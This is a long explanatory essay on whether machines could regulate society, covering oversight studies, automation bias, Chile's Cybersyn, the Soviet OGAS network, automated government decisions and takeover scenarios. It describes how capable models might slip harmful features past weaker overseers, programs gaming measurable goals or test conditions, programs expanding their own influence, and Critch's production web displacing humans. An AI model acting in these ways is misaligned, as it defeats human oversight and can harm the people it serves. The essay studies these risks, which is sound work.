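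The prices prove only that the plan is the best one for the figures in the model, and those figures may be wrong. Many claims that a regulator of society would make have no such proof. If a machine predicts that a tax reform will reduce unemployment over the next five years, the controller can't confirm it by multiplying two numbers. Checking that a plan has no seriously harmful side effects is even harder, because the controller would have to search through everything the plan might cause.

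### What a disagreement reveals

When two machines disagree, their controller often has a better option than tossing a coin. Suppose one machine recommends closing a coal mine and the other recommends keeping it open. If they predict the same costs and job losses but weigh them differently, the disagreement is about values, and people are entitled to decide that themselves. If they predict different numbers of lost jobs, the government can check which machine has forecast better in the past, or close one pit first and count the jobs lost. If the two plans are almost equally good by every standard, tossing a coin does little harm. Lem's controller is helpless only when the difference is large and nobody can explain or test it.

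Comparing machines' decisions can also save people much of the work of checking them. Suppose two programs each make the same million yes-or-no decisions a day, each gets 5 per cent wrong, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 9.5 per cent of cases, or 95,000, which people can review. Both will be wrong in only 0.25 per cent of cases, so about 2,500 errors will go unnoticed. If the programs always make the same mistakes, however, they will never disagree, and all 50,000 errors will go unnoticed.

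Today's language models do not make mistakes independently of one another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of several hundred models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when different companies had made them. A government that bought its coordinator and its controller's machine from different suppliers might therefore get much less protection than it expected.

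Lem briefly suggests "antagonistic" machines that control one another, and doubts that they would help. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested something similar in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of a language model argued for different answers to a question about a story. The judges could not read the story, but they saw the arguments and the passages the models quoted from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had no arguments to read. But each question had a correct answer, and a quotation from the story could often settle it, whereas a debate about next year's economy would have no such text to quote.

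People could also use a ladder of machines, trusting a modest one to check a slightly better one, which then checks a better one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, had stronger and weaker language models play four games in which one tried to get something past the other. They then estimated how often such a ladder would work if the top machine were 400 points above the trusted one on the chess Elo scale. A player with that lead scores about ten points out of eleven. The estimated success rate was about 52 per cent in debates but only about 10 per cent when the overseer had to find a harmful feature hidden in computer code.

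These estimates support Lem's view in cases where a capable machine has a reason to hide something. However, they come from games between particular models, and a regulator would not necessarily work against the people who check it. A controller who was unsure whether it would do so would still want better odds than one in ten.

### Judging by results

People rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. A patient can't check a surgeon's judgement during an operation, but a hospital can compare patients' survival rates under different surgeons. A society could judge its regulator the same way, by looking at prices, employment and public order. It wouldn't need to know how the machine achieved these results, just as the buyer of Ashby's water bath needed only its temperature record.

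Judging a regulator by its results works well when those results are frequent, quick and easy to compare, but badly when the aim is to prevent rare disasters. Suppose one program runs an electricity grid with a 4 per cent chance of a major blackout each year, and a better program would have a 2 per cent chance. Over 25 years, the worse program has a 36 per cent chance of causing no blackout at all, and the better one a 60 per cent chance. After 25 years without a blackout, the public would have very little evidence of which program it had.

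Results can also mislead when the regulator affects what people measure. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The cars polluted far more on the road. Engineers did this deliberately, but a machine that learns from its test scores might develop similar behaviour without anyone intending it. Independent measurements on the road revealed the higher emissions, so people inspecting a machine regulator would also need data that the machine doesn't control.

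### Auditing a million decisions

A benefits agency or a tax office makes many small decisions rather than one large plan. If its program made a million decisions a day and a person needed five minutes to review each one, reviewing them all would take about 83,000 hours. The agency would need some 10,400 reviewers working eight hours each, every day, so the program would save little labour.

The agency could review a random sample instead. Four reviewers can check about 400 decisions in a day. If 20 of the 400 are wrong, the agency can estimate that the program's overall error rate is about 5 per cent, and be fairly confident that the true figure is within roughly 2 percentage points of that. The margin would be widest, at about 5 points, if the error rate were near 50 per cent. It barely depends on how many decisions the program makes, so the same four reviewers would be enough for ten million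 decisions.

Rare faults are much harder to find by checking a random sample of decisions. If a fault affects a proportion p of decisions, a random sample of n includes at least one faulty decision with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Decisions sampled | Reviewers for one day | Fault in 1 case per 100 | Fault in 1 per 1,000 | Fault in 1 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 98% | 33% | 4% |
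| 3,000 | 31 | over 99% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 313 | over 99% | over 99% | 95% |

A fault in one case per 10,000 harms a hundred people a day at this agency. At 400 reviews a day, the agency would need 75 days to have a 95 per cent chance of reviewing even one such case, and by then the fault would have harmed 7,500 people. The reviewer would also have to recognize the fault, which might look like an ordinary decision.

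Auditors can do better if they have some idea where to look. For example, if the fault affects only people who have changed their names, and they make up 1 per cent of applicants, then it affects one in a hundred people in that group. A sample of 400 from the group would include at least one case 98 per cent of the time.

The people affected can supply the hint. If five of the hundred people harmed each day appeal, their complaints may reveal the fault much sooner than the sample would. This works only if people know the program decided their case, can see that the decision is wrong, and have somewhere to complain. A job applicant who never learns that a program passed her over, for example, can't appeal.

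Sampling therefore answers Lem when regulation consists of many similar decisions, as in most dealings between citizens and officials. Auditors can't use it to check a coordinator's single plan for a national economy, because they can't draw a sample from one decision.

### How well people oversee machines

People who are able to check a machine may not do so in practice. Psychologists call it automation bias when people follow an automated aid despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the aid did not report it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without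 the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

Experts are better at resisting a machine's wrong suggestions, but they are still often misled. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all levels of experience assessed about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got only 20 per cent right and the most experienced 46 per cent.

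Training in the use of AI may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All the doctors had taken a course on AI. Half received advice from a language model with errors inserted in three of the cases, and the other half received advice without errors. The doctors whose advice contained errors scored about 73 per cent, and the others scored about 85 per cent.

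Lem thought controllers would fail because the problems exceeded their capacity, but the students and doctors in these experiments failed at tasks they could have done themselves. So his dilemma may understate the difficulty, since people can stop checking long before the machine outthinks them. But a failure of attention is easier to fix than a lack of ability, for instance by having people record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

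People do not always defer to algorithms. In three survey experiments in the Netherlands, participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance, made by either an algorithm or a human expert, that other evidence contradicted. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, and the second, with 904, people trusted the algorithm no more than the expert. But in the second, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Overseers with this bias would be less likely to correct a machine's wrongly negative predictions about members of such minorities.

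The third Dutch experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither bias. It took place shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal may have made the civil servants unusually alert to algorithmic bias. If so, oversight can improve when officials know what kind of error to expect, though it is unclear how long that alertness lasts.

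Human oversight did not prevent discrimination in an experiment published in 2025 by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system discriminated by gender, and another was programmed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory version as the fair one. Decisions made with the fair version were less biased, but the participants' own prejudices still affected them. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness.

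This is among the strongest evidence against relying on individual overseers, because the participants worked in the relevant professions. It doesn't show that the bias was undetectable. An auditor can tell that a program favours men by comparing a few thousand of its recommendations, but the pattern is hard to see when reviewing one application at a time, as these overseers did.

The best example of successful oversight came about by accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a program to help them decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the program display some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with those they should have seen. The workers did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the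 program when its score was wrong. This was true even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

The call workers had spoken to the person who made the report and could look up the family's records. Having this information to compare with the score probably explains much of their success. An overseer who sees only what the machine displays is more like Ashby's signalman in the fog. But the workers' success does not show that people could oversee a machine far more capable than they are, because the Allegheny County program predicts something that experienced workers can also judge for themselves.

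*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the evidence most relevant to Lem's case. It combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two working together. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the system working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the machine at the task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the machine was better. People who are worse than the machine at a task also seem to be worse at telling when it is wrong.

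Lem wrote that final decisions might remain in human hands forever, but that whenever people overruled the machine, they would find that its choice would have been better. After several painful lessons, they would follow its advice. The 106 experiments support his prediction for the average case, but an average can hide the cases that matter most. An overseer whose corrections cause a hundred small losses and prevent one catastrophe may be well worth keeping, and experiments with a few dozen cases per person will rarely include the catastrophe.

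Governments have made human oversight their standard safeguard. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that these policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The final version of the paper covers 41 such policies. Green concludes that people can't do the oversight the policies assign them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them.

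Working conditions make the task harder. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes his remark that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. At the agency with a million decisions a day, cutting each review from five minutes to thirty seconds would reduce the staff needed from 10,400 to about 1,040. A person would still see every case, as a rule might require, but could do little in thirty seconds except agree.

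Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting a program, the agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its overseers can do what it expects of them. The public could then review both claims. An agency could test its overseers with little effort by slipping known errors into the cases they review and counting how many they catch. The test would not work for a coordinator like Lem's, because nobody would know which of its decisions were errors.

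## What have states handed to computers so far?

The most ambitious attempts to regulate a national economy by computer came before the personal computer. Chile built part of one such system, Cybersyn, between 1971 and 1973. Soviet scientists designed a much larger network, OGAS, but their government never built it as planned. States now let computers make enormous numbers of decisions, but mostly in narrow tasks such as balancing a power grid or calculating income tax.

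### Chile's Project Cybersyn

Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president of Chile in 1970 and began to nationalize industry. By the end of 1971 the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. Fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in the first year had been on the government's own list of firms to nationalize, according to *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006), and workers sometimes seized factories against Allende's wishes. The government replaced the old managers with appointees called interventors and divided these posts equally among the coalition's parties, whether or not each had enough competent candidates. The public sector became harder to supervise as it grew.

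In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency CORFO, asked Stafford Beer for help. Beer, whose self-regulating steel mill Lem had criticized, arrived in Santiago that November. He brought a scheme called the viable system model, which he had based on the human nervous system. It divides any organization that can survive into five levels. In a nationalized enterprise, they would be:

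1. The individual plants, which run themselves within set limits.
2. A channel that carries production figures between the plants and up to their superiors, which Beer compared to the spinal cord.
3. A director of operations, who keeps the plants working together from day to day.
4. An office for development and future planning, which most Chilean state enterprises lacked.
5. The chief executive, who sets the overall direction and the required output.

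The upper two levels step in only when a problem threatens the whole enterprise and the director of operations has not solved it within a given time. Ashby had argued that a dictator can regulate no more than one person's capacity allows. Beer's design works within that limit by having the plants deal with most of the variety themselves and pass up only what they can't handle. Beer thought the same five levels recur at every scale, so the model could apply to a plant, an enterprise, an industry or a nation.

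Chile had little equipment for such a system. In 1968 it had fewer than 50 computers from its three American suppliers, and Cybersyn got time on a single mainframe. The team began on an IBM machine and moved to a less busy one when results took more than 48 hours to come back. It connected the factories with telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone lines and similar links. Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn* that the state telecommunications company had 400 of them in storage because the previous government had bought them and never installed them. Beer promised real-time control in his early reports, but each firm could send its figures only once a day.

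The software, called Cyberstride, selected which of those figures needed attention. Engineers visited each factory, chose about five critical variables and set an acceptable range for each. One variable was "social unease", measured by the proportion of employees absent that day. The program discarded normal values and interpreted the others using Bayesian statistics, which revise the probabilities of competing explanations as new data arrive. If a cement works that usually made 400 tonnes a day reported 350, the figure could reflect a single bad day, a lasting drop to a lower level or the start of a decline. A second low figure would make the single bad day less likely, and the program would adjust its forecast.

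If a variable left its range, Cyberstride would warn the factory's interventor, who had a fixed period to solve the problem. The warning would go to the industry's committee only after that period, and then to CORFO's management. Beer called the choice of these periods "designing freedom", because a longer period gave a factory more independence. On the scale of four degrees, Cyberstride only calculated. It proposed no remedies, although its timer would have determined when a factory's superiors heard about a problem.

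In practice, the system departed even from this modest design. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled that his office ran the figures every afternoon and sent the results straight to CORFO without notifying the interventors. This removed the head start meant to protect the factories' autonomy.

Cybersyn's two other parts never came into regular use. One was an economic simulator, which the government hoped to use to test policies before adopting them, but it remained experimental. The other was an operations room with seven chairs in a circle and screens on the walls. It had large buttons instead of keyboards because Beer assumed the men in the chairs would not be able to type. The team finished a prototype of the room in late December 1972.

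### The truckers' strike

In October 1972 about 40,000 truck drivers went on strike to stop the economy, and shopkeepers and professional associations joined them. The simulator and the operations room were not ready, so the government relied on the telex network. Officials learned from about 2,000 messages a day which roads were open and which places were short of fuel. An energy official at CORFO credited the network with coordinating the 200 trucks that remained loyal to the government. Allende stayed in office, but he had to bring three senior military officers into his cabinet.

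The mainframe had little to do with this success, since people wrote the messages, read them and gave the orders. The government had lacked information about its own country, and telex machines supplied it. Afterwards CORFO used the network to write a daily report for the president with figures a few days old, whereas national statistics had previously taken six months. By May 1973 the system included, to some degree, 26.7 per cent of the nationalized firms, and these firms earned half of the sector's revenue.

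Cybersyn could not help with most of the problems that were destroying the government. It tracked production, while Chile suffered from runaway inflation, black-market hoarding, falling copper prices and a lack of foreign credit, which the United States was working to cut off. Flores, by then economy minister, concluded that the system could not regulate problems of that size. When the truck drivers struck again in August 1973, the network could locate the available trucks but could not stop the government's opponents from attacking them. In Ashby's terms, the regulator lacked responses, and a faster computer would not have supplied foreign credit or protected the roads. Nobody can say how a finished Cybersyn would have performed in a calmer country, because the army overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973. The officers tried to understand the system, failed and dismantled the operations room.

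### What workers had to do with it

Allende wanted the system to decentralize power, reduce bureaucracy and give workers a part in running it. When Beer explained the model to him and reached the fifth level, which Beer had meant for the president, Allende said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people). Beer argued that nobody was better qualified to model a factory than someone who had spent his life working in it, and he planned simple operations rooms with blackboards for the factories.

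Little of this happened. Engineers had instructions to consult workers' committees, but many talked down to the workers or dealt only with managers. Most workers never knew Cybersyn existed. At the appliance maker MADEMSA, employees did use the production figures as a basis for bonuses, but the factory dropped the system when its interventor left. A team member who modelled textile factories wrote to Beer in April 1973 that managers accepted the work only as a tool for "more effective traditional management".

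Beer warned that his tools might become "instruments of oppression" if people adopted them without the rest of the plan. According to him, members of Chile's opposition parties praised the design apart from its worker participation, and the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems. Wiener had feared the use of such machines for oppression more than the machines themselves.

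### The Soviet OGAS network

Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, accepted the argument from complexity and quantified it. The socialist magazine Cosmonaut has published a translated, openly sympathetic account of his ideas. Like Lem, Glushkov wrote of an information barrier, but he described two. Humanity met the first when economies outgrew the clan, and overcame it with money and hierarchical management. The second began in the 1930s, when these were no longer enough, and he thought only computers could overcome it.

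He estimated that managing the Soviet economy took about 10¹⁴ mathematical operations a year in the 1930s and 10¹⁶ by the mid-1970s. If a person without a machine can do a million a year, the work would have needed 100 million people in the 1930s and 10 billion in the 1970s, more than twice the world's population at the time.

The figure of 10 billion clerks makes more sense as an estimate of what good central planning would take than of what keeps an economy going, since the Soviet economy ran without them. It also rests on Glushkov's own assumptions. In 1962 he had also predicted that planning on paper would need almost forty times as many officials by 1980. The state neither hired these officials nor built his network. It got by with poor plans, shortages and slowing growth until 1991, which is roughly Ashby's option of lowering standards.

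Glushkov's design had three tiers: a computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in other large cities and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and other important places. Existing telephone lines would connect them, and any terminal could contact any other. The network would collect data on production, help planners calculate plans and, in the most radical version, replace cash with electronic payments.

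Glushkov told the prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin, that the programme would be harder to organize than the space and nuclear programmes combined. He put the cost at 20 billion roubles over three five-year plans. He was seeking funding when he forecast that the first 5 billion would pay for themselves within five years and that the whole programme would return at least 100 billion over fifteen. Some later accounts give 100 billion as the cost, but in Glushkov's memoirs that figure is the return.

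Small versions were built. A management system that started work at a television factory in Lviv in 1967 reportedly raised output by 7 per cent and cut stocks by 20 per cent, though these figures include no comparison with a similar factory. e-flux's *The Great Accelerator* describes a Donetsk pilot for the national design. It worked at regional, city and district level, and handled steel production, trolleybus traffic, accounts and data on "labour quality".

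### Why the ministries blocked it

Colonel Anatoly Kitov, a specialist in military computing, had earlier suggested that the army's computer centres could work on economic problems in peacetime. As Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, the army refused to mix military and civilian work.

Foreign observers took the Soviet plans more seriously than some Soviet ministers did. The CIA set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics. In October 1962, one of President Kennedy's closest aides warned in a memo that the Soviet commitment to the field would give the Soviets "a tremendous advantage" (quoted in Gerovitch, 2008).

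Glushkov also had rivals at home. In 1965 the government adopted a reform that judged firms by sales and profit. He complained that its supporters had told Kosygin it would cost no more than the paper for the decree. On 1 October 1970 he presented his plan to the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest committee. According to New East Digital Archive, Kosygin and the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had both promised to support him, but neither attended. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the network, which came under the Central Statistical Administration and which he saw as a threat to his own ministry. The Politburo denied the funding, and the party congress of 1971 approved only separate systems for local use.

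Those separate systems let each ministry keep its own data and machines, which were often incompatible with those of other ministries. The systems therefore could not give planners a view of the whole economy, which was Glushkov's main aim.

Peters (2016), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, blames the Soviet Union's failure to build a national computer network on unregulated competition among self-interested institutions. The Americans, by contrast, built ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, with state subsidies and cooperation among researchers. In his summary, the capitalists behaved like socialists and the socialists like capitalists. In ASEEES's *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, he also argues that technocratic reformers struggled to account for the informal side of the Soviet economy, including favours and unofficial deals between managers. A network that recorded every delivery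 would have exposed them.

The ministries stopped the project for political reasons before anyone could discover whether the computers were fast enough. Glushkov's estimate of 10¹⁶ operations comes to about 320 million a second when spread over a year. The BESM-6, the leading Soviet computer of the late 1960s, did about a million a second, so some 320 of them running without a break would have been enough. The Soviet Union eventually built about 350. Shalizi's estimate suggests that finding the best plan for every product would have taken far more computing power.

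OGAS is evidence against the last step of the argument from complexity. The Soviet state wanted a planned and stable economy and employed capable computer scientists. One of the best of them told the state that it could not manage without handing regulation to computers. Officials still declined to do so, because the machine would have taken over work that gave them their power.

### Machines that decide alone

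Today the purest examples of the fourth degree are in electricity. The grid of continental Europe runs at 50 hertz, and the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. Selected power stations and batteries then raise their output, each following a simple rule, without any person choosing the response. If the frequency is off by 0.2 hertz, they must deliver their full reserve within 30 seconds.

Such rules protect only against the disturbances they were designed for. The European grid operators' association found that during the Iberian blackout of April 2025, automatic defences disconnected customers as the frequency fell but could not prevent the collapse. The trouble had begun with excessive voltage, which many Spanish solar and wind plants were not set up to reduce. At that moment, the grid lacked available responses rather than computing speed.

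Stock exchanges use similar rules to interrupt trading. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the markets reopened each time. China introduced its own version on 4 January 2016, which paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after 7 per cent. The rule closed the market that day, and again on 7 January after less than half an hour of trading. Regulators then suspended it. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before the rule could lock them in. If so, the rule caused part of the disturbance because traders reacted to it, much as Dubarle had expected players to react to the game.

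Tax offices and benefits agencies use computer programs to decide many simple cases. German law has allowed fully automatic tax assessments since 2017, but an official has to look at the return if the taxpayer writes a comment in a special field. In 2020 Sweden's national audit office examined automated decisions on income tax, parental benefit and learner drivers' permits. It found that automation had made the agencies more efficient and their decisions more uniform, but that the agencies did too little to check the results. Uniformity also means that an error in the rules affects everyone they apply to, as happened with Robodebt, Australia's automated debt notice scheme.

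Content moderation is the largest case that involves judgement. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms must give a reason whenever they remove or restrict a post, and say whether a machine found the post and whether a machine made the decision. All but the smallest platforms send these statements to a public database. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed its first 100 days, during which the eight largest social media platforms reported 353 million decisions, or about 3.5 million a day. An error rate of 1 per cent would mean about 35,000 mistakes a day. The researchers also found that much of the data was inconsistent, especially X's, so the platforms' reports are a weak basis for calculating the exact share of decisions that were automated.

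The platforms are private, and most of their decisions enforce their own terms of use. But the states that made the law rely on the platforms to limit illegal material, so their programs are part of how Europe regulates public speech.

### Machines that advise, draft or wait for a veto

The programs that run electricity markets fall between the machine that decides alone and the one that only advises. In Texas, a program calculates every five minutes how much each power station should generate, given the stations' offers and the capacity of the lines. Its instructions go out unless control room staff step in. Nobody could do this calculation by hand, but the program also produces a set of prices, like those of labour and steel in the example of the pumps and valves, which people can use to check whether a cheaper plan exists.

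Welfare agencies often use programs to choose whom to investigate. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used one to flag housing benefit claims as likely to contain fraud or error, and officials then reviewed them. In a pilot, 64 per cent of the claims it flagged as high risk were wrong. *The Guardian* reported in June 2024 that over three years of normal use the share was only 34 to 37 per cent, so officials had investigated some 200,000 people whose claims were correct.

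Some governments have begun to use AI to write rules. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would connect laws with court rulings and public services and suggest changes. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster, but it will take years to learn whether the resulting laws work better.

*The Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team created by President Trump, had an AI tool to review about 200,000 US federal rules and help meet a target of abolishing half of them by January 2026. The housing department had used it on more than a thousand sections of its regulations in under two weeks, and an employee said it had misread the law several times. By the deadline, the government had repealed far fewer than half the rules. Repealing a rule takes longer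 than reading it because repeal usually requires a published proposal, public comments and a justification that can hold up in court.

The same month, *ProPublica* reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft new rules with Google's Gemini, and that officials had told staff a draft might take 20 minutes. Formally, the draft is advice, since an official has to sign the rule, but how much the official decides depends on how carefully anyone reads the draft.

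AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task by themselves, have entered government mostly as assistants. In late 2025 the American tax authority began introducing agents from the software company Salesforce in several offices, including those of its lawyers and appeals staff. Salesforce said the agents had no authority to make final decisions or pay out money. In January 2026 the British government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for job seekers on its public website. Ukraine went slightly further in September 2025, when it launched an assistant on its Diia portal that can issue a certificate of income when a citizen asks for one. The assistant completes the whole transaction by itself, but it has nothing to decide because the tax records determine what the certificate says.

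### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. He said it would take over decisions on public tenders step by step and make them "100 per cent" free of corruption. That would move decisions involving a great deal of money to the fourth degree.

Diella had been an assistant on the government's website since January of that year and had helped to issue some 36,600 documents. The decree on its new role as minister made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting it up and running it. The appointment did not by itself transfer any tenders to Diella.

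Handing tenders to a program would also leave open who writes the criteria, supplies the data and maintains the software. In December 2025 Albanian prosecutors placed the head of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest, on suspicion of manipulating tenders. The suspicion did not concern Diella's own decisions, but it points to a weakness in Rama's promise, because a program may still depend on people who can be bribed.

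### Do machines regulate better than people?

Computers are plainly better than people at some tasks. No human operator could adjust thousands of power stations within seconds. In Pittsburgh, traffic lights that responded to approaching vehicles cut travel times by about a quarter in a trial at nine junctions. But the trial compared them with lights on fixed timings, not with police officers directing traffic.

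Content moderation allows a rarer comparison between machines and people. When the pandemic sent YouTube's reviewers home in spring 2020, the company let its programs remove more videos without human review. Removals roughly doubled to about 11 million between April and June. Users appealed some 320,000 removals, and YouTube restored about half of the appealed videos, up from about a quarter before. The company had set the programs to remove more videos in doubtful cases, so the result reflects that choice as well as the programs' ability. YouTube later brought back more human review.

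Most of the successes come from machines applying rules that people wrote and can understand, but faster and more often than officials could. Circuit breakers, frequency reserves and tax formulas all work this way. The Texas dispatch program does calculations that a person couldn't, but within a model that engineers chose. The designers of programs that judge posts can't state the rule that leads to each decision, and these programs' errors are the hardest to count. None of these systems chooses its own aims or weighs one public purpose against another, as Lem's coordinators would.

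Forecasting is the closest thing to a test of that broader ability, because a regulator has to predict damage in order to act before it happens. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared language models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101. Based on the trend at the time, the institute expected the models to match the superforecasters around the end of 2026. In tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025 and fourth in the next round, ahead of nearly all the human entrants.

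Programs that forecast this well would be useful to any ministry, and they weaken Dubarle's doubt about the volume of information. They do less to weaken his doubt about people reacting to predictions, because most questions in these contests concern events that the forecasts do not affect, such as an election abroad.

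## How could control pass to machines without a decision to hand it over?

Allende's government decided to build Cybersyn, the Politburo refused to fund OGAS, and a decree made Diella a minister. Each was a decision that somebody could have made differently. Lem thought that machines could come to regulate almost the whole of society without any such decision. In "Doubts and Antinomies" he describes systems that people at first use only to watch a few unusually important or complex processes. As society grows more complex, people have to extend these systems to one area after another to keep society's vital variables within limits, until the systems control practically all of social life. Lem expected this to happen in countries with quite different political systems, once their technology had advanced far enough.

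Lem denies that the machines would want this. He writes that only persons can be selfish or desire power, and these regulators would not be persons. People might still see greed in the way the machines took over one part of life after another, and Lem expects a new mythology that credits the machines with intentions. He compares the situation to the cave of Polyphemus in the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus tells the giant that his name is Nobody. When Odysseus attacks him, the giant can only shout that nobody is hurting him. In Lem's version there is also nobody to accuse, and what happens is for our own good.

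### Drift and dependence

The best-known later statement of the idea comes from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician and terrorist whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. *The Washington Post* printed the manifesto in September 1995, after Kaczynski had offered to stop the attacks if a leading newspaper published it. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came across one passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which names Kaczynski only on the following page. Joy (2000) quoted the passage at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*, bringing it to a different readership. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

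The passage supposes that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people. Kaczynski expected people to let these machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. He did not expect people to hand over power on purpose, or machines to seize it. Meanwhile, society's problems would grow more complex, until people could no longer make the decisions that kept the system running. The machines would then effectively be in control, and people would depend on them so heavily that switching them off "would amount to suicide".

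That last step equates dependence with loss of control. A city can't switch off its water supply either, but its council can still change the company that runs it and replace the pumps one at a time. People who depend on a system keep some control as long as they can tell which part is at fault and replace it with something better. Kaczynski's argument therefore relies mostly on his earlier claim that people would no longer understand the decisions.

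He also wrote that if people did keep control, a tiny elite would run the large systems. Since nobody would need the masses' labour, the elite could kill them, reduce their birth rate or keep them as contented as domestic animals. Wiener had similarly warned that a few people would use machines to control everyone else.

Joy found support for the passage in the work of Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher. Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out after a land bridge let in slightly more efficient mammals from the north. In a completely free market, he argued, robotic industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could not afford the necessities of life. Governments could delay this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output. Moravec's argument applies even to tasks simple enough for people to do, as long as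 robots can do them more cheaply.

Joy proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous work, especially on technologies that can copy themselves. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that these technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Joy also discussed Kurzweil's idea of people merging with robots with his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer. Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That may be true, but getting used to each change is also how people would drift in Kaczynski's account.

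### Measurable goals and competing firms

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a more technical account in a 2019 online essay, *What failure looks like*. Developers train a program by scoring its results, so they need something they can measure. He expected machine learning to greatly improve people's ability to get what they can measure, but to do less for their ability to get what they want. One of his examples is the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime.

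Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. One program plans better patrols, which prevent 100 burglaries, so reports fall to 540. Another redesigns the reporting form, making it so tedious that only half of all victims complete it. Reports fall to 500, although the number of burglaries has not changed. A police force that judges programs by reported crime will choose the one that redesigned the form.

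People can notice this and choose a better measure, such as a survey of households. Christiano thought such repairs would work for a while. But as the programs and their effects became more complex, people would need other programs to find the faults, and they would have to train those on measurable goals too. In the end, millions of programs, each pursuing some simple goal, would obstruct attempts at large-scale reform. He also thought training might produce programs that tend to expand their own influence, because programs that do so are harder to remove. Programs could do this without the selfishness that Lem ruled out.

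Christiano did not consider this the most likely future. In the discussion of his essay, he wrote that he expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether catastrophe from bad measures alone is likely enough to worry about, though it does not claim that any of its three objections is decisive. One reason for doubt is that better programs could also help people reason and see through misleading measures. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano later described the most likely dangerous world as one in which very few people understand the most important fields.

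Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, put more weight on competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines software that helps managers run their companies. It works so well that it replaces most managers, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, property and power begin to trade mainly with one another because they can close deals faster that way. Critch calls this network the production web. It sells people cheap goods, so nobody can easily show a court that it has harmed consumers. By the time people realize that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

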